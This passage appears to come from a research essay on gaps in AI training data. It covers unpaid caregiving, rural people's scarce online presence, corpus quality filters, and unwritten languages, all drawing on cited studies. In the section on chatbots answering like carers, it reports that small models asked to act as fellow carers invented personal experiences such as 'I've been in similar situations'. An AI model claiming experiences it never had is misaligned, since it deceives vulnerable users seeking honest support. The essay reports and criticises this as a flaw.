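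NPR met one of these workers, Shoba Kirubakaran, in a textile factory in the southern Indian city of Karur. She was wearing a head camera for the third time while packing aprons, and learned from the reporter that the footage was for training robots. She has worked there for ten years, six days a week, and earns $90 a month, which has helped her and her husband, a rickshaw driver, raise two sons. "I only know how to do this job," she said. The footage shows how she packs an apron, but these few details of her life are online only because a reporter came to ask about the camera.

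## Caregiving and people who depend on care

People spend 16.4 billion hours a day on unpaid care, according to a 2018 estimate by the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, based on data from 64 countries. That is about as much as two billion people working eight-hour days. Women do 76.2% of the work, according to UN News' *‘Global care crisis’ set to affect 2.3 billion people*. They average 4 hours 25 minutes a day and men 1 hour 23 minutes, according to The Swaddle's *ILO Report Clarifies the Gendered Burden of Unpaid Carework Around the World*. UN Women's *Care* (2024) reports a slightly smaller gap, with women and girls doing more than 2.5 times as many hours as men. The ILO counts housework such as cooking and cleaning as care, so hands-on care is a smaller part of these totals.

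National surveys separate care as a main activity from care given alongside other activities. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), about 6,100 people described their previous day to interviewers, activity by activity. Among adults living with a child under six, women spent 2.8 hours a day on childcare as their main activity and men spent 1.7. Adults living with a child under 13 spent 5.1 hours a day minding a child while doing something else. National Partnership for Women & Families' *Americans’ Unpaid Caregiving is Worth More Than $1 Trillion Each Year* (2026) uses the same survey to calculate a much lower average across everyone, including people who look after nobody, of 234 hours a year per person, or about 38 minutes a day.

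Even a time diary misses some care. Except for minding children under 13, the survey records only people's main activity. If our carer reads the news while listening for her father's cough, the diary records the reading. Follow-up questions about eldercare may capture some of the missing care. On days when Americans look after an older person, they spend an average of 3.9 hours doing so, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *28 percent of eldercare providers engaged in eldercare on a given day* (2026).

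Two papers allow a rough estimate of how often dementia carers write online about the care they give. *Perceptions and Utilization of Online Peer Support Among Informal Dementia Caregivers* (Yin, Stratton and colleagues, 2024) cites 16 billion hours of unpaid care in the United States in 2021, from over 11 million carers, or about four hours a day each. To build a chatbot for such carers, Ni, Park and colleagues (2026), in *One Question, Four Voices*, collected more than 50,000 posts and 300,000 comments from Reddit and from ALZConnected, a forum run by the Alzheimer's Association. If carers had written all of them in a single year, that would be one message for every 46,000 hours of care. The collection is incomplete, and carers also write blogs and use Facebook. But even if the true number of messages were a hundred times higher, someone who gives five hours of care a day would write only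 one message every three months.

### Why the hours leave so little public text

Carers have little time to write. Yin and colleagues surveyed 140 dementia carers. Two-thirds gave care every day, and more than a quarter were also looking after at least one child. Forty hadn't used an online community in the previous three months, even to read, and the most common reason they gave was lack of time.

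Caregiving is also repetitive. A daughter who moves her father's pillow every afternoon has no reason, by Grice's maxim of quantity, to tell anyone about it, and she is more likely to post on the day he falls.

Many details of caregiving belong to someone else's private life. A woman's full account of an afternoon caring for her father would include how he eats, washes and uses the toilet. He may not want strangers to read that, and a person with advanced dementia can't give permission. Researchers hold such details back too. Ni and colleagues paraphrased and shortened the posts they used as examples and kept the originals private.

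Paid carers regularly write shift notes, medication charts and care plans, but these records are confidential. Employers and privacy laws often forbid carers to publish anything that could identify a patient. A home carer may know more than any blogger about feeding someone after a stroke without ever having posted about it.

Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, point out that carers may hide guilt, resentment or exhaustion for fear of seeming selfish. Chatbots let them talk about these feelings in private. *Avoiding Social Judgment, Seeking Privacy* (2026) describes chatbots' appeal to mothers, who can ask sensitive questions without the harsh comments they might get in a Facebook group. Le's worry that questions will move from public forums to private chats may therefore apply especially to care. But crawlers can't read most Facebook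 groups, so a move from those groups to chatbots may be a bigger loss for other mothers than for training data.

### The care that people do write about

The web has a large amount of writing about care, including parenting blogs, support forums and memoirs of illness. For *RubRIX*, Goel, Lee and colleagues (2026) gathered over 20,000 posts by carers from just two websites. Some quality filters remove an unusually large share of pages by self-described mothers, but at lenient settings they keep most of them. What a model learns about care depends mainly on which carers write and what sort of day they are having when they do.

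The 140 people in the survey by Yin and colleagues came to it through the Alzheimer's Association's website or its forum. Of these, 88% were women, 90% were White and 64% had at least a four-year degree. Two-thirds gave care daily, compared with 25% of all Americans who look after an older person (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025). Dementia requires more care than most conditions of old age, which must explain part of the difference, but people who help only once a week probably also have less reason to visit such a website.

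Among carers who have found a site like this, those who use forums seem demographically similar to those who don't. In the survey, forum use was associated with believing that online support from other carers is valuable, but not with age, sex, race or education. *Use of an Online Forum for Relatives of People With Psychosis*, which followed relatives in a trial of online support, found only small differences in sex and education between forum users and non-users. Nobody aged 70 or over posted, although some read others' posts. Both studies leave out carers who never looked for help online.

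A few people write much of the text. *Caring for a Family Member with Psychosis or Bipolar Disorder* reports that 93% of users on the forum from that trial posted five times or fewer. Kim and Noh found the same skew among commenters on Korean news. A forum with thousands of members may therefore mostly record the lives of a few dozen.

Carers also tend to post when something is wrong. *Informal Caregivers Connecting on the Web* found daily struggles, resentment and guilt on five forums. The 85 questions Ni and colleagues studied came from a board called "Asking for Help". The replies are warmer. Goel, Goyal and colleagues sampled 1,000 replies to dementia carers and found seven kinds of personal story, including warnings, advice from experience, accounts of grief, and reassurance for people who feel guilty. Across their whole collection, replies contained about four times as many positive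 words as negative ones.

Carers tend to post on forums when they need help, so forums are a good source on what carers find hard but don't show how much of care is hard. Chatting about the neighbour's dog may be the best part of the afternoon for a daughter and the father she looks after, but she doesn't need help with that, so she has no reason to post. A system that learned about care mainly from these forums might describe carers as wanting most of all to stop providing it.

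### People who cannot write their own account

Infants, people with advanced dementia and people with profound intellectual disabilities can't write about their lives, so giving carers more free time or crawling more of the web would not produce first-hand accounts from them. Web text about them comes from relatives, clinicians and researchers, and most case notes about them stay private.

Researchers can test such second-hand accounts while the person is still able to answer questions. *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024) pooled 96 studies in which people with dementia and a proxy, usually a relative, rated the person's quality of life on the same questionnaire. Proxies usually gave lower ratings. The average gap was 0.53 standard deviations when proxies gave their own opinion and 0.25 when they answered as they thought the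 person would. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average proxy rating would fall at about the 30th percentile of the self-ratings in the first case and the 40th in the second.

*Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer's Disease (QoL-AD)* reports on a European study of 1,330 people with dementia. They rated their quality of life at 33.2 on average, and proxies rated it at 29.8, on a scale from 13 to 52. Self-ratings and proxy ratings of the same person also agreed poorly.

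According to research that Engel and colleagues cite, the gap arises partly because people with dementia tend to compare themselves with others their age, while relatives compare them with how they used to be. Relatives also judge visible things such as mobility better than they judge feelings, and a carer's own mood and sense of burden can affect the rating. The proxy's rating isn't necessarily the wrong one, since people with dementia may be unaware of some of their difficulties.

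The evidence that asking a different question halves the gap is weaker than it appears, because only two of the 96 studies asked proxies both questions. Most of the comparison is therefore between different groups of people, who often filled in different questionnaires. On one questionnaire, DEMQOL, proxies gave higher ratings than the people they were rating gave themselves.

It isn't clear who can best rate quality of life on behalf of a person with dementia. *Agreement Between Proxy-Rated and Self-Reported Quality of Life for Persons With Dementia* (Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues, 2020) found that in Japan, visiting nurses' ratings matched self-reports more closely than relatives' ratings did. *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia* (Robertson, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) found no overall difference between the ratings of relatives and care home staff. Both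 findings can be true, because two groups can give the same average rating and still differ in how closely they match each person's own rating.

These comparisons include only people who can answer. The average participant in the studies that Engel and colleagues pooled had moderate dementia. Patients and their relatives tend to disagree more as the disease gets worse, so the gap could be larger for people who can no longer answer. Infants and people who have had a profound intellectual disability from birth have never given a self-report to compare with the proxy's answers.

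Relatives who write online about someone with dementia mostly give their own view of that person's life, which is further from the person's own view than their guess at what the person would say. A model trained on their posts could underestimate how content people with dementia are. Asking the model what the person would say, instead of how the person is doing, might help, as it seems to with relatives. But the model would still be drawing on the same posts.

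### What people learn by caring

Care ethics is a branch of moral philosophy that starts from the fact that people depend on each other. It grew out of *In a Different Voice* (1982), in which the psychologist Carol Gilligan criticised theories of moral development for ranking impartial principles above a sense of responsibility to particular people. Nel Noddings, in *Caring* (1984), described how a carer pays such close attention to another person that that person's needs begin to motivate the carer like her own. She thought caring is complete only when the other person responds, even if just with a smile. Virginia Held treats care as both a value and a practice, one that people can do well or badly and get better at.

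Eva Kittay's daughter Sesha has profound intellectual disabilities and doesn't speak. Drawing on their life together, Kittay argues that philosophers, who have often defined a person by the ability to reason, overlook things about Sesha that anyone who looks after her would notice, such as her love of music.

On these accounts, the carer in our example knows something specific to her father, not a general fact about stroke patients. She learned by watching him that his breathing changes before he pushes, and she can tell from his stiffening when she has got it wrong.

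Books can teach this kind of attention too. In Tolstoy's *The Death of Ivan Ilyich*, the servant Gerasim spends hours holding up a dying man's legs because this eases the man's pain. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has argued that novels can train people to notice morally important details. Most people who know about Sesha learned about her from Kittay's books. A language model may have learned from more novels and memoirs of illness than any nurse could read.

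The objection is convincing about the general lesson. A reader of Tolstoy can learn to ask what would make a particular man more comfortable, but no novel contains the answer for the father in our example. A model could get that answer from his daughter, if she noticed it and described it, or perhaps from a camera. The model would also need some way to find out that it had been wrong, such as the father stiffening, and novels don't give readers that kind of feedback.

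Some evidence suggests that records of people at work contain caring habits that those people leave out when they explain what they do. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a language model wrote guidance for novices based on experts' conversations. Novices who used it came closer to the experts' level of care in their replies than novices who used guidance written by the experts. The model's guidance included a step about ending with encouragement, while the experts' guidance had no separate step for showing care. However, a model that hadn't seen the conversations also included two steps for showing care, so part of the advantage may come from the model's earlier training.

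### Chatbots that answer like carers

Ni and colleagues tested whether giving a model carers' posts would make it answer more like a carer. They put the 85 forum questions to GPT-4, to GPT-4 with the four most similar forum discussions added to each question, and to four physicians, then compared the answers with the replies carers had posted. Carers told stories about particular days and raised matters such as money and legal authority. Both versions of GPT-4 gave long, formal lists of advice. The added posts hardly changed the style of the answers, although annotators could see the influence of 82% of the posts they checked.

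This doesn't show that a model can't learn a carer's voice from text. GPT-4 and the physicians were instructed to imagine themselves in their office with the carer, which called for a professional's voice.

Goel, Goyal and colleagues asked three small models to answer as fellow carers. The table shows how often certain kinds of words occurred in the models' answers and in real carers' replies.

| Kind of word | Carers | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini | MedGemma 4B |
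|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I", "me", "my" | 4.2% | 1.7% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| "You", "your" | 3.4% | 6.8% | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| Anxiety | 0.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Sadness | 0.7% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The carers wrote more about themselves than the models did, and less about the person asking. The models used about four times as many words for anxiety as the carers, probably because they kept naming the other person's feelings. When the models claimed personal experience, they had to make it up, as in "I've been in similar situations".

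Automatic measures can give this style high scores. In the study by Ni and colleagues, a standard emotion classifier gave GPT-4 with the added posts an average "caring" score of 0.81, compared with 0.45 for the physicians and 0.33 for the people looking after someone with dementia. The difference probably reflects stock phrases such as "I'm sorry you're going through this" rather than how much each group cared.

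### Who judges the advice

Carers have judged models in only a few of these tests, and most of those few were small. In *Mapping Caregiver Needs to AI Chatbot Design* (2025), 16 dementia carers tried a chatbot called Carey, and 15 found it helpful or very helpful with the mental strain of caring. The other preferred to talk to a person. Many of those who liked it wanted it to be more proactive and better suited to the complications of their lives.

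In *Empowering Informal Caregivers of Persons With Early-Stage Dementia by Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people with experience of dementia care to compare two versions of ChatGPT-4o on 32 questions. The version with added guidance on dementia care scored higher for relevance, satisfaction and practical usefulness, but not for accuracy or trustworthiness. Most of the judges were probably not family carers, because *Evaluating Large Language Models to Support Dementia Caregivers* (Oh, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes what appears to be the same study, with ten health professionals and two carers.

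Ratings of a model's answers can depend on who gives them. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, experts and carers of children assessed five models' answers about an operation on the penis. The two groups ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.89, although five models are too few for a precise figure. But experts gave ChatGPT-4o a middling score for medical quality, while carers gave it low scores for empathy and for addressing their concerns.

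Other studies use people with no particular experience of care. In *Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen* (Goel, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 125 paid online participants rated answers to dementia carers' questions. They tended to find the more directive answers more helpful and trustworthy, even though those answers often contained more of the faults on a checklist the researchers had developed with clinicians.

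That checklist comes from *RubRIX* and draws on care ethics. The political theorist Joan Tronto listed qualities that good care requires, and the checklist pairs each quality with a way a chatbot can fail: attentiveness with inattention, competence with false information, responsibility with overconfidence, responsiveness with agreeing with a carer's harmful ideas, and solidarity with stigmatizing language. When six models revised their answers using feedback based on the checklist, the number of faults fell by 45% to 98%. However, another language model both supplied the feedback and counted the faults, so some of the improvement may come from tailoring answers to that model. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) also uses a model as judge, in a test about fake bus stops that care homes put up to calm residents who want to leave.

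A few trials measure carers' wellbeing rather than their opinions of the answers. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* describes a trial with 274 carers in 43 countries, in which an automated chatbot course modestly reduced depression and the sense of burden after a month, by 0.37 and 0.34 standard deviations. According to the review, researchers often test newer systems based on language models with stand-ins such as students.

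Carers, professionals, paid strangers or other models made all these judgments. The people with dementia and the children awaiting surgery, whom the advice was about, did not rate any of it.

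## Rural life

Most adults in the countryside could write about their own lives, but more than a third of rural people aren't online. The gap between city and countryside has narrowed, according to ITU, but it remains very wide in poor countries. ITU (2025) put the rural rate in low-income countries at 14%, about a third of the urban rate. In Africa, 55% of city residents and 21% of rural residents were online, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Only 36% of Africa connected despite six billion global online population*. ITU's *Little progress in bridging the urban-rural divide* (2024) estimated that 1.8 billion of the 2.6 billion people then offline lived in rural areas. (ITU revises its past estimates every year, so figures from different editions don't form a trend.)

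The gap in internet access has almost closed in rich countries, where city residents are only 1.1 times as likely as rural residents to be online, according to ITU's *The urban-rural divide remains wide in regions with low penetration* (2025). If access were the main obstacle to posting, rural people in these countries should post nearly as much as everyone else.

### Five times as many tweets

In the United States in 2013, people in rural areas posted less on social media than people in large cities. *A Tale of Cities* (Hecht and Stephens, 2014) compared counties at the centre of large cities with entirely rural ones, using 56.7 million tweets that carried a location, 52 million photos from Flickr, and 11.1 million check-ins from Foursquare, an app people use to announce which café or shop they are in.

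To do this, they had to work out where people lived, because a tourist from San Francisco who tweets from Yosemite for five days shouldn't count as a rural user. One method assigned each user to the county they had posted from most. The other counted users as local to any county where they had made posts at least ten days apart. The table shows how many times higher each per-resident figure was in core urban counties.

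| Per resident | County posted from most | Posts at least ten days apart |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Tweets over the users' whole history | 5.3 | not calculated |
| Flickr photos | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Foursquare users | 24.4 | 8.7 |
| Foursquare check-ins | 23.1 | 18.4 |

The average urban user had written about 1.5 times as many tweets as the average rural user (5.3 divided by 3.5), so most of the gap came from how many people tweeted at all. The data include only people who attached a location to at least one tweet, so the true gap would be smaller if rural users did that less often. Urban Americans were not close to five times as likely as rural Americans to be online in 2013, so internet access can explain only a small part of the gap.

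Foursquare's 24-fold gap is probably so large because a place with one shop gives people little reason to check in, a possibility Hecht and Stephens raise. This is a reason not to treat the gap as typical, since its size depends on what a platform is for.

### Tourists, bots and people who live there

After these corrections, Hecht and Stephens still could not filter all the tourists out of their data. Nine of the ten counties with the most Flickr users per resident contained a national park or a similar attraction. When they used only the location of each photo, San Juan County in Colorado, which has a scenic highway and very few inhabitants, had 1.19 Flickr users for every resident.

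There can be plenty of text and pictures online about a rural place but little from the people who live there. For example, walkers might post hundreds of reviews of a hill village, praising how quiet it is. A shepherd who lives there might care more about the price of feed and the bus that no longer runs, but post nothing. The reviews may be accurate, but a system trained on them could present quiet as what matters most in the village.

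Wikipedia has the same problem, but its text comes from software as well as visitors. *Not at Home on the Range* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2016) analysed 218,709 English articles about places in the United States and found more articles per resident in the countryside than in cities, partly because Wikipedia aims to have an article on every incorporated town, however small. Entirely rural counties had 467 potential local editors for each article, compared with 2,238 in core urban counties.

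Johnson and colleagues traced who wrote the words in each article. They counted an editor as locally focused if at least a tenth of that person's edits to articles about places were about the county.

| Source of the text | Core urban counties | Entirely rural counties |
|---|---|---|
| Locally focused editors | 37.6% | 4% |
| Bots and batch-editing tools (median) | 4.5% | 23.4% |

In many of the rural counties, bots and batch tools produced over 60% of the text. Much of it lists the numbers of people, households and families in the last census.

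The measure of local focus is based on which places people edit articles about, not where they live, so two coders checked whether it was useful by reading 25 articles about places in entirely rural counties. Rich local information, such as history, culture or well-known residents, made up 61% of the text by locally focused editors and 24% of the text by others.

These figures give a rough estimate of who supplies the local detail. Locally focused editors wrote 4% of the rural text, and 61% of that is about 2.5%. Other human editors wrote about 73%, and 24% of that is about 17%. The estimate mixes averages with medians and relies on a small sample, but it suggests that people with no particular focus on a rural county wrote most of the local detail about it. They were less likely to include such detail but wrote far more text. Some of them may have grown up there but also edit many other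 articles.

OpenStreetMap, a world map drawn by volunteers, had similar gaps. In the United States, rural roads and buildings had fewer labels explaining what they were and were more often added through bulk uploads of government data. Such uploads weren't possible in China, which restricts the use of detailed official map data. As a result, Chinese cities had more mapped roads and buildings per resident than the countryside, while in the United States the countryside had more. Without bots, many rural places might have no text or map data at all, though the text bots produce is dull and their maps are sparse.

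Volunteers may not fill these gaps on their own. In Thebault-Spieker and Hecht's *Geographic Biases are ‘Born, not Made’*, OpenStreetMap contributors mostly kept editing the same places, and the same kinds of places, for as long as they took part. Recruiting rural residents would probably help more than waiting for existing contributors to start editing rural places. But rural areas have 467 potential editors per article, so residents would have to take part at several times the urban rate to give each article as many editors as an urban one.

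Johnson and colleagues also found that links in Wikipedia articles about rural counties tend to point to the same few pages, such as the one on the US census. They warn that systems relying on these articles may not reliably distinguish one rural place from another. This is a reason to test current language models on small places, but it doesn't prove that they fail, because they are trained on much more than Wikipedia.

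*Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) examined models' answers about restaurants in major US cities rather than rural areas. Models from different families had some of the same blind spots, which the researchers think may come from their training data rather than from a flaw in any one model. They caution that smaller cities may differ. They also note that businesses can now pay to become more visible in models' answers, which would favour those with more money to spend than a village café is likely to have.

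### What a filter made of school newspapers

Wikipedia also affects which other pages reach a corpus, because developers have used it as reference text for quality filters. OpenAI's 2020 filter for GPT-3 used Wikipedia along with books and pages that Reddit users had linked to.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description. Their version is a simple statistical classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it on 240 million words each of reference text and Common Crawl text, and it could tell the two apart 92% of the time. It gives each new text a score from 0 to 1, which is the estimated probability that the text belongs with the reference collection.

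To compare writers from different places, the researchers needed one kind of text that people write all over the country, so they collected 910,000 articles that high school newspapers at 1,410 US schools published between 2010 and 2019. They matched 968 of the schools with census and education data, then used a regression to estimate how a school's average score changes with one factor when the others stay the same.

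The coefficient for rural population was −0.069. If two schools are alike in everything else the researchers measured, the regression predicts that the average score will be 0.069 lower (6.9 points on a scale of 0 to 100) for a school in an entirely rural county than for one in an entirely urban county. Most counties are mixed, and an increase of 14 percentage points in the rural share of the population lowers the predicted score by only about one point.

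Other disadvantages often come with being rural, and they add up. In an invented example, a school with 2,000 students is in a fully urban county, in an area where half the adults have degrees and a typical home costs $400,000. Another school has 250 students and is in a fully rural county, in an area where 15% of adults have degrees and homes cost $100,000. The predicted difference between their scores is

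0.069 + (0.059 × 0.35) + (0.010 × 2) + (0.006 × 3) ≈ 0.128

or about 13 points. The terms stand for rural population, education, home values and school size. The 2 and the 3 are the number of times that home values and student numbers double between the second school and the first.

The regression accounts for only 14% of the variation in schools' scores, so being rural is a weak predictor of how a school's newspaper will score. The rural effect is also hard to separate from politics. When Gururangan and colleagues added the county's 2016 Republican vote share, the rural coefficient shrank to −0.021 and was no longer statistically significant. They preferred the version without votes because they thought wealth and geography were more likely than parents' politics to affect students' writing. That choice is reasonable, but the data alone can't confirm it. Adding each school's racial make-up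 left the rural coefficient almost unchanged, at −0.073.

An article's subject affected its score much more than the school's location did. In a second regression, on 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and an article about sports scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. The regression on schools did not control for subject, so part of the rural gap could come from rural students writing less about national politics.

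In the paper's examples, a report on the footballer Colin Kaepernick's advertisement for Nike scored 0.99. A short piece in which a graduating student remembers a silly English class and tells younger students to drink coffee and hand in their work scored 0.001, though it describes more of what it was like to go to that school.

The filter's scores didn't measure other qualities, such as accuracy, that might justify rejecting such writing. Gururangan and colleagues scored about 17,600 news articles from outlets that fact-checkers rate as either reliable or unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two groups. One article that accused the German government of starving unvaccinated people scored 0.93.

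They also scored 12,100 essays from an English test for foreign students. The question a student answered predicted the score far better than the examiners' grade did. Essays about whether advertisements exaggerate averaged 0.74, while essays about whether to travel in a tour group, which tended to draw on personal experience, averaged 0.05.

The researchers measured scores, so their results don't show how many rural articles a developer would have thrown away. The sample leaves out schools without an online newspaper, which probably include some of the poorest. The filter is six years old, but a newer educational classifier would probably also give the graduating student's piece a low score, because the piece teaches nothing a textbook would cover.

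### Ants in a mango tree

Farmers also know many things they have little reason to write down. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott called such knowledge *mētis*, a Greek word for cunning or practical skill. It overlaps with tacit knowledge, but Scott emphasised that it is specific to a place and that people get it by living and working there.

Scott thought that official records leave out most of rural life because officials write down only what they need to tax or manage something. German foresters in the late eighteenth century, for example, measured a forest by the wood it would yield. Their tables left out the fodder, berries and medicinal plants that villagers gathered there. The foresters then planted new forests to fit the tables, in straight rows of a single species. The first trees grew well, but later plantings did worse, partly because the old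 mixture of plants and animals had kept the soil healthy.

Scott saw an example of mētis while living in a Malaysian village, where red ants were ruining the fruit on a mango tree. An older villager, Mat Isa, knew that a smaller black ant would fight the red ones, and that its queens liked to lay eggs inside the curled, dry leaves of the nipah palm. He put leaves near the black ants' nests, waited some weeks until the leaves were full of eggs, and leaned them against the tree. The black ants hatched and drove the red ants away.

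This story is in print because Scott, a visiting academic, wrote it down. A visitor who stays long enough to watch people work can record things that a holidaymaker would miss and that residents might think too ordinary to mention. A language model can learn the trick from Scott's book, and the trick may work wherever the same ants live. The model is much less likely to learn where the black ants nest around a particular house, since only the people who live there need to know.

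Critics object that Scott romanticizes local knowledge. People can do a job for years without noticing something important about it, as the economists Rema Hanna, Sendhil Mullainathan and Joshua Schwartzstein showed in a 2014 study of seaweed farmers in Indonesia. The farmers grow seaweed from pieces tied to lines in the sea, but they paid little attention to the size of the pieces. Trials suggested that they could earn more by changing it. Farmers who took part in the trials didn't change their methods until they saw a summary of the results.

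If all those farmers had kept blogs, a model trained on the blogs would probably have learned nothing about the best size, because the farmers hadn't noticed that size mattered. The outsiders' report was the better source on that question, but it would be a poor substitute for the blogs on whether a farmer would rather work longer hours for more money or be home by noon.

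## Oral traditions and unwritten languages

The Indonesian seaweed farmers could have kept blogs only if they knew how to write. UNDP's *The words that change lives* (2026) reports that 739 million adults have not fully mastered reading and writing. Two-thirds are women, and they live mostly in sub-Saharan Africa and in Central and Southern Asia, according to UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*. The share of adults who can read rose from 86% in 2015 to 88% in 2024.

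Many of these people speak Hindi, Bengali or another language with an enormous written literature, but others speak a language that nobody writes. The 28th edition of Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, listed 7,159 living languages. Ethnologue's *FAQs (Frequently Asked Questions)* says 4,153 of them have a developed writing system and about 3,000 are probably unwritten. The ScriptSource database counts only 917 languages with no writing at all, according to Omniglot.

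Part of that gap may come from definitions. Ethnologue generally counts a script only if someone has published works in it, and it excludes scripts that people use mainly for texting and social media. A language can therefore be listed as "unwritten" even though its speakers regularly message each other in it. An alphabet can also count as developed even if few speakers can read it.

Even written languages have very unequal shares of the web. English has made up a little over 40% of the pages in Common Crawl's archives in recent years, and Russian, German, Japanese, Spanish, French and Chinese have had roughly 4% to 6% each. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* found 122 languages with less than 0.1% each in an archive from 2026. The title's figure of 1.7 billion is shaky, because Keenable had speaker estimates for only seven of the 122. Most of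 the world's languages don't appear in such a list, because the software that labels the pages recognises fewer than 200.

English probably makes up a larger share of Common Crawl than of the web as a whole, but it is hard to say how much larger. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, while OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, estimates that English accounts for 20% of web pages. Common Crawl considers English overrepresented and started a project in December 2024 to get help from speakers of other languages.

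### Languages with more speakers than pages

Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but little online text, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a lot. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) looks for such mismatches among 7,613 languages by giving each language two scores. "Vitality" combines the number of first-language speakers with a standard rating of how securely parents pass the language on and how much institutions support it. "Digitality" combines the language's presence in Common Crawl, Wikipedia, language archives, and the datasets and models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing them. Subtracting vitality from digitality shows how far a language's online presence falls short of its strength offline.

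| Group | Vitality | Digitality | Share of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongholds | High | High | 33% |
| Digital Echoes | Low | High | 6% |
| Fading Voices | Low | Low | 36% |
| Invisible Giants | High | Low | 27% |

Most of the roughly 2,000 Invisible Giants, the paper's main finding, can't have millions of speakers, although Khanna and Li describe them that way. Only about 400 languages have a million or more first-language speakers, and many of those, like English and Hindi, are Strongholds. To count as a giant, a language only has to score above the dividing line for vitality, which many languages with a few tens of thousands of speakers could do.

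It isn't clear where that line is, either. The paper puts it at the median, but the two high-vitality groups contain about 60% of the languages, and at most half of the languages can be above the median.

The scores also count some material that speakers didn't produce. An archived grammar written by a linguist raises a language's digitality just as an archived recording of a speaker would. The scores don't count private messages. Khanna and Li acknowledge this but point out that such messages, like our carer's texts to her sister, don't train models anyway.

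The paper attributes the pattern to colonial rule, which favoured European languages in schools and government, and its map shows most of the neglected languages in formerly colonized regions. But it doesn't test this explanation against others, such as income or internet access. Its more modest claim, that a language can be healthy offline and nearly absent online, is well supported, so a shortage of online text is poor evidence that a language is dying out.

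### White bears and the Vai script

Recording and transcribing oral traditions would supply most of what is missing if they differ from written ones only in medium. But if people who don't write also think differently, even an accurate transcript could mislead a reader or model that treats it as ordinary prose.

The best-known evidence that people who can't read or write think differently comes from the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, who interviewed villagers in Central Asia in 1931 and 1932. He told them that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. One man replied that he had only ever seen a black bear and that each place has its own animals. Luria also showed people pictures of a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log and asked which didn't belong. Many refused to leave out the log, because the tools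 would be useless without it. People with even a little schooling usually gave the answers Luria expected.

In 1963, the anthropologist Jack Goody and his co-author Ian Watt argued that writing changes what a society can remember. Around 1900, people in Gonja, a state in what is now northern Ghana, said that its founder had seven sons, who each ruled one of its seven divisions. Two of the divisions later disappeared, and sixty years on, people said the founder had five sons. They had changed the story to fit the present, and scholars noticed only because British officials had written down the earlier version. In *Orality and Literacy* (1982), Walter Ong combined such findings into a general theory. Ong held that people who have never known writing think about practical situations, using formulas and repetition to help them remember, and that writing makes abstract analysis possible.

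Ruth Finnegan, an anthropologist who studied storytelling among the Limba of Sierra Leone, rejected this "great divide". She thought oral traditions vary too much for any one description to fit them. Some singers improvise, whereas Somali poets might work on a poem for days before anyone heard it, and reciters then tried to repeat it word for word. The Limba also discussed language itself, which the theory suggests people without writing would seldom do. And most societies mix speech and writing, so few people rely entirely on one or the other.

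Luria's interviews couldn't settle the question, because the villagers who had learned to read had also gone to school and often worked on the new collective farms. Any of these could have changed their answers. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole separated the effects of reading from those of schooling by studying the Vai of Liberia. The Vai have their own script, which one of them invented in the nineteenth century. People learn it from friends or relatives, not at school, and use it for letters and accounts. Other Vai learn English at school or Arabic through the Qur'an, and many don't read at all.

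Scribner and Cole gave all these groups similar tasks, including sorting objects and solving logic puzzles like the one about the bears. Knowing the Vai script made little difference to either. Schooling made more difference, mostly to how well people could explain their answers. The script had narrower effects that matched how people used it. Vai readers were better than non-readers at explaining a board game to someone who couldn't see it, which is a bit like writing a clear letter. They were also better at understanding sentences that a speaker broke into syllables, a skill that reading the script requires. People who had memorized parts of the Qur'an were better at recalling a growing list of words in order.

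These results are strong evidence against the idea that learning to read transforms how people reason. They don't affect Goody's point about Gonja, since two sons can still drop out of an oral tradition if nobody writes them down. This evidence suggests that oral traditions differ from written ones mainly in medium, though the medium affects what survives.

They also suggest that the man who wouldn't commit himself on the bears may have understood the logic but thought it wrong to vouch for something he hadn't seen. Most readers know him only from a psychologist's account of a test he failed.

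The Vai also show that literacy alone doesn't put a community's life into a corpus. They wrote mainly letters and private records, and Fukui looked for Wikipedia articles in the Vai script but found no usable text.

### The miller and the notary

Most of what models can read about people who didn't write comes from people who had some business with them. Missionaries wrote grammars so that they could translate scripture, tax officials listed land and households, and courts took down testimony. SIL Global, which publishes the language catalogue Ethnologue, began in the 1930s by training Bible translators. In many languages, the longest text is the New Testament. A model could learn such a language mostly from a book about first-century Palestine and learn little about the people who speak it.

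In *Silencing the Past* (1995), the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot distinguished four moments when parts of the past go missing: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts to tell a story, and when they decide which stories matter. One of his examples is Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, an African-born colonel in the Haitian Revolution. The colonel's rival Henry Christophe had him killed, became king, and built a palace called Sans-Souci near where the colonel died. Sans Souci left few traces in documents, and later writers often assumed that Christophe named the palace after Frederick the Great's at Potsdam.

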